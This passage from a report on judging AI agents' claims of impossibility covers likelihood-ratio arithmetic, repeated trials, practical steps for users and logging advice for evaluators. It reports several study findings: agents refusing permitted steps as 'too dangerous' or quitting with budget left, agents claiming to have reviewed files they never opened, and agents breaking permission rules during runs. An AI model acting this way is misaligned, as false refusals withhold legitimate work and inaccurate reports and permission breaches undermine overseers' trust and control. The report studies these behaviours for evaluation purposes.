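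Successful runs that broke a rule averaged 80 steps, compared with 56 for those that didn't. Harder cases explain part of the difference, since they need more steps and involve more permissions. When Vasudevan and colleagues compared runs by the same model on the same case, the gap shrank to six steps. The first permission failure in a successful run typically came 42% of the way through, so these agents weren't mainly breaking rules in a final effort to finish. Longer runs give an agent more chances to break a rule, but the evidence doesn't show that persistence itself makes it careless.

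## How much a statement of limitation should change one's estimate

Making an agent continue costs money and can do damage, so a user who reads "this can't be done" needs to know how far the sentence has shifted the odds. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (how often the model makes the statement when the limit is real) ÷ (how often it makes the statement when the limit is not real)

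A ratio of 1 means the statement is no evidence, because the model makes it equally often whether or not the limit is real. For any other ratio, you multiply your earlier odds that the limit is real by the ratio to get the new odds. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4.

In the planning study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, models declared a problem unsolvable in 32 of 360 attempts at unsolvable problems and in one of 1,440 attempts at solvable ones:

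(32/360) ÷ (1/1,440) = 128

One attempt in five was at an unsolvable problem, so the odds that a problem was unsolvable started at 1 to 4. A claim of impossibility multiplies those odds by 128, to 32 to 1, or a 97% chance. This matches the raw counts, in which 32 of the 33 claims were correct.

When the model does not state a limit, the likelihood ratio is (328/360) ÷ (1,439/1,440), or about 0.91. This lowers the chance that the problem is unsolvable only from 20% to 18.6% (328 of the 1,767 attempts without such a statement). Silence did not reliably indicate success either, as only about 26% of those attempts produced a working plan.

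The same ratio leads to different conclusions when impossible tasks are rarer or more common:

| Share of tasks that are impossible | Chance after a claim of impossibility | Chance after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 56% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 97% | 18.6% |
| 50% | 99% | 48% |

Someone who almost always sets possible tasks should therefore treat this claim as only slightly more likely to be true than false, even though the ratio is very high.

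The figure of 128 is also uncertain because it depends on a single false claim. Two false claims would have halved it. If the models' true rate were 5.6 false claims per 1,440 attempts, there would still be about a 1 in 40 chance of seeing at most one, and the ratio would be only 23. The chance that a claim is true would then be 85% instead of 97%. Even this understates the uncertainty, because the models attempted the same 50 problems repeatedly, so the attempts were not independent.

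The correct claims also cluster on a few tasks and models. Without the robot whose grippers could never pick up a ball, the detection rate for whole plans is 4.2%, and dividing that by the same rate of false claims gives a ratio of 60. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash made 27 of the 32 detections, while the two smaller models from the same families made five in 180 attempts. A ratio therefore applies to a particular model on particular tasks, and the settings can matter too. Cheng and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-122B stopped on 42% of tasks with a missing tool when it reasoned before replying and on 28% when it didn't.

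### Why verdicts on an agent's own goals weigh less

The security agents that Kang and colleagues studied reached a goal about half as often in runs where they had called it impossible. For DeepSeek, the odds of failure were 3.6 to 1 without such a judgement and 8.4 to 1 with one, or 2.4 times as high. For MiMo, they were 2.5 times as high. The likelihood ratio can't be higher than these factors, because it measures the change from the odds across all runs, which include those with the judgement. It may be lower, because the comparison favoured runs without the judgement.

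The gap between 128 and 2.4 exists partly because the models had different information. A planning problem comes with a complete list of rules, so a model can in principle work out from the text that no plan exists. A security agent that calls a goal impossible has only a record of failed approaches, and an untried approach may still work.

Models also make one kind of statement more readily than the other. The planning models had to give up on a problem to declare it unsolvable, and they hardly ever did so. The security agents wrote their judgements in working notes and then carried on, and most of DeepSeek's runs contained at least one such judgement. A statement that a model often makes on tasks it could finish can't have a high ratio. If the model says "I can't" on 20% of those tasks, the ratio is at most 5, even if it also says so on every task it would fail.

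Difficulty also matters. On the hardest arithmetic puzzles in the study by Guan and colleagues, Qwen3-32B declined about 30% of those it couldn't solve and 10% of those it could. With that ratio of 3, a refusal would raise an even chance of failure to 75%. These studies used different models and tasks, so we can't say how much each factor contributes, but a model's statement about its own prospects on a hard task seems to justify only a modest change in one's estimate.

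### What would establish a capacity limit

Repeated attempts are better evidence than anything a model says, but the evidence accumulates slowly. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, ten attempts will all fail about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Rejecting that 10% rate at the usual 5% significance level takes 29 consecutive failures, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%.

| Success rate to rule out | Chance that ten attempts all fail | Consecutive failures needed |
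|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 30% | 3% | 9 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

No number of failures can show that a model's success rate on a task is zero. For a capacity limit, it is enough to show that the rate is too low to justify the price of an attempt. If a finished task is worth $20 and an attempt costs $3, an attempt is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above 15%. Ruling out a chance that high with 95% confidence takes 19 failures in a row, which cost $57. Few users will spend that much to learn that a $20 task is beyond a model, so this kind of testing is mostly a job for evaluators.

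The same arithmetic can be used to compare statements with failed attempts. Suppose a model either can't do a task at all or has a 30% chance of succeeding on each attempt. Each failure then multiplies the odds that it can't do the task by 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43. A statement with a ratio of 2.4 shifts the odds as much as two to three failures would, and one with a ratio of 128 shifts them as much as nearly 14.

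All this assumes that the attempts are independent. Attempts in one conversation aren't, so each trial needs a fresh context with no notes from earlier ones. The trials also need some randomness. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues ran nearly all their tests at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token. Repeating a run at that setting gives almost the same text, so 29 failures would be little more evidence than one.

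Fresh, random attempts can still fail for the same reason, such as a missing tool or a misleading sentence in the prompt. Twenty-nine failures are therefore evidence against the whole set-up of model, prompt, tools and budget, and it makes sense to vary the prompt before attributing them to the model.

Each attempt must also have enough budget, and the agent must use it. If the agent abandons 29 runs early, this shows that it tends to stop, but may show nothing about its ability. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a generous design, with ten independent runs on each of 40 security puzzles, up to 2.5 million tokens per run and no cap on the number of actions. Even with that design, an agent with a 10% success rate on one of the puzzles could easily fail all ten runs.

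### What to do when an agent says it can't

Most users can afford only a few further attempts, so each should remove a possible explanation for the stop.

1. Identify the limit that the agent is claiming: ability, budget, means or permission, or willingness. If it lacks permission, decide whether to grant it before asking the agent to continue.
2. Check the budget and tools yourself, using the token count, the code for why the reply ended, the tool list and the access rights.
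3. Ask what the agent tried, and compare its answer with the log.
4. Start a fresh session that contains the findings but not the verdict that the task is impossible.
5. Split the task into parts, and list what each part requires before any work begins.
6. Check the result with something other than the agent's opinion, ideally tests that it can't change.

The advice to identify the limit and ask what the agent tried comes from practitioners. Dubois and colleagues similarly tell people who analyse logs to establish the prompts, tools, limits and error messages before interpreting an agent's behaviour, but their guide collects current practice and doesn't test it. There is stronger evidence for comparing the agent's answer with the log, because Smyth and colleagues found agents that claimed to have reviewed files they had never opened. Checking the budget and tools needs no experiment, because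 the facts are available outside the model.

Some experimental evidence supports restarting without the verdict. Kang and colleagues varied when their software replaced the history with a summary and what the summary could contain. In some conditions, the software replaced the history early, as soon as attempts to stop began to cluster. In some, it told the model to list any judgement that a task was impossible under "Unproven conclusions", worded as "I have not yet found a way to achieve X". The table shows DeepSeek's results on the 21 easier tasks.

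| What happened when the agent tried to stop | Average goals reached, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| The run ended | 3.51 |
| It continued, with ordinary summaries | 5.95 |
| It continued, with the history deleted and only working code kept | 5.17 |
| It continued, with verdicts marked as unproven | 5.32 |
| It continued, with early restarts | 6.14 |
| It continued, with early restarts and verdicts marked as unproven | 6.65 |

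The paper concludes that both changes helped, but marking verdicts as unproven helped only in combination with early restarts. On its own, it scored lower than ordinary summaries. These differences are small for 21 tasks that vary widely in difficulty, so any of them could be luck. When the software compacted the history at 250,000 tokens instead of 850,000, the combined method scored 5.49, slightly below the 5.68 for ordinary summaries. MiMo's score rose more with the combination, from 6.38 to 7.62.

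In one DeepSeek run, the agent declared its remaining goals unattainable. The next summary listed this claim as unproven, and the agent later took full control of the target program. This run shows that a restart can help, but not how often it does. The result for deleted histories suggests that a restart should keep a record of what failed, since deleting the whole history may lose useful findings.

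Most of the evidence for splitting the task concerns noticing missing tools. When one model planned and another carried out the plan, Cheng and colleagues found that replacing the planner changed the rate of wrongly continuing by 10 to 15 percentage points, while replacing the other model changed it by about 2 to 4. The benefit therefore seems to come from working out the requirements in advance. It is less clear whether splitting also helps an agent finish a task that is possible. In an experiment by Cai and colleagues, agents completed far more when software kept track of the items for them, but nobody had divided the work into smaller jobs.

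Strong evidence supports an independent check, because agents judge finished work poorly. Kaddour and colleagues found that prompting reviewers to look for bugs made them less overconfident, but they still gave 45% of failed work at least a 70% chance of success, down from 72%. Asking several models offers less protection than one might expect. Before the work began, the three models in that study all made the same pass-or-fail prediction on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

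### What evaluators should record

A benchmark that reports only passes and failures gives the same score to an agent that tried everything and failed as to one that gave up after five minutes. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists refusals among the reasons scores can understate ability. These include "soft refusals", in which a model stops engaging without explanation. The paper also distinguishes runs that the agent chose to end from runs that ended at a limit on steps, time or spending.

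Kang and colleagues recorded how runs ended. When agents were free to stop, they ended most runs themselves. Of the few other runs, nine of MiMo's hit a limit on reply length, three of DeepSeek's crashed and one filled the context window. A cut-off reply calls for a higher limit, a crash calls for a repair, and an early stop calls for asking the agent to continue.

A keyword search can miss cases where a model refuses or stops early. Dubois and colleagues examined the logs of their security puzzles because scores were unexpectedly low. Some agents had declined key steps as "too dangerous", and others had stopped halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few cases but missed others, because the models refused in many ways. The guide recommends using language models to search for these cases. Kirgis and colleagues add that people should check the labels this produces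 on logs not used to develop the search.

Evaluators then have to decide how to score an early stop. Guidelines from METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models, separate "spurious" failures from "real" ones. Spurious failures include false claims of inability, doing part of a task and suggesting that someone else do the rest, and giving up with plenty of tokens left. Evaluators can fix the cause and rerun the task, correct the mistake and continue from there, or count the run as a success. Every failed run needs a written explanation that an outsider can check against the log. METR calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

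Counting an early stop as a success usually gives the agent too much credit. When Kang and colleagues made agents continue, only about half of the runs gained anything after the first stop. Evaluators can test what the agent can do, rather than assume it, by rerunning or continuing the task. They could also report one score with the agent free to stop and another with it made to continue, since the first is relevant to users who will leave the agent alone.

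The test may be at fault. Kirgis and colleagues examined 50 customer-service tasks and found errors or ambiguities in 25. When those 25 were removed, the average share of tasks that an agent got right in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some of this rise would have occurred even if the removed tasks had been sound, because the researchers looked for faults mainly in tasks that nearly every agent failed. Still, an agent that objected to one of the faulty tasks could have been right, and an evaluator who recorded only a failure would have missed that.

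There is little official guidance on testing agents. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover tests of agents and refers evaluators to other work, including work by METR and the US standards agency NIST. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31, 2026, on a first public draft of its guidance.

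A log should record at least the agent's exact words when it first proposed to stop, the budget left at that point, the tools and permissions it had, what ended the run, and what happened if the agent continued. To estimate a likelihood ratio, researchers need to count the tasks the agent could do and the tasks it couldn't, each with and without a statement of limitation. Studies often leave out how many feasible tasks the agent said it couldn't do. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, GPT-5.5 stopped on 76.5% of the infeasible tasks, but the paper doesn't give its rate of stopping on feasible ones. If that rate was 5%, the ratio is about 15, and if it was 40%, the ratio is below 2.
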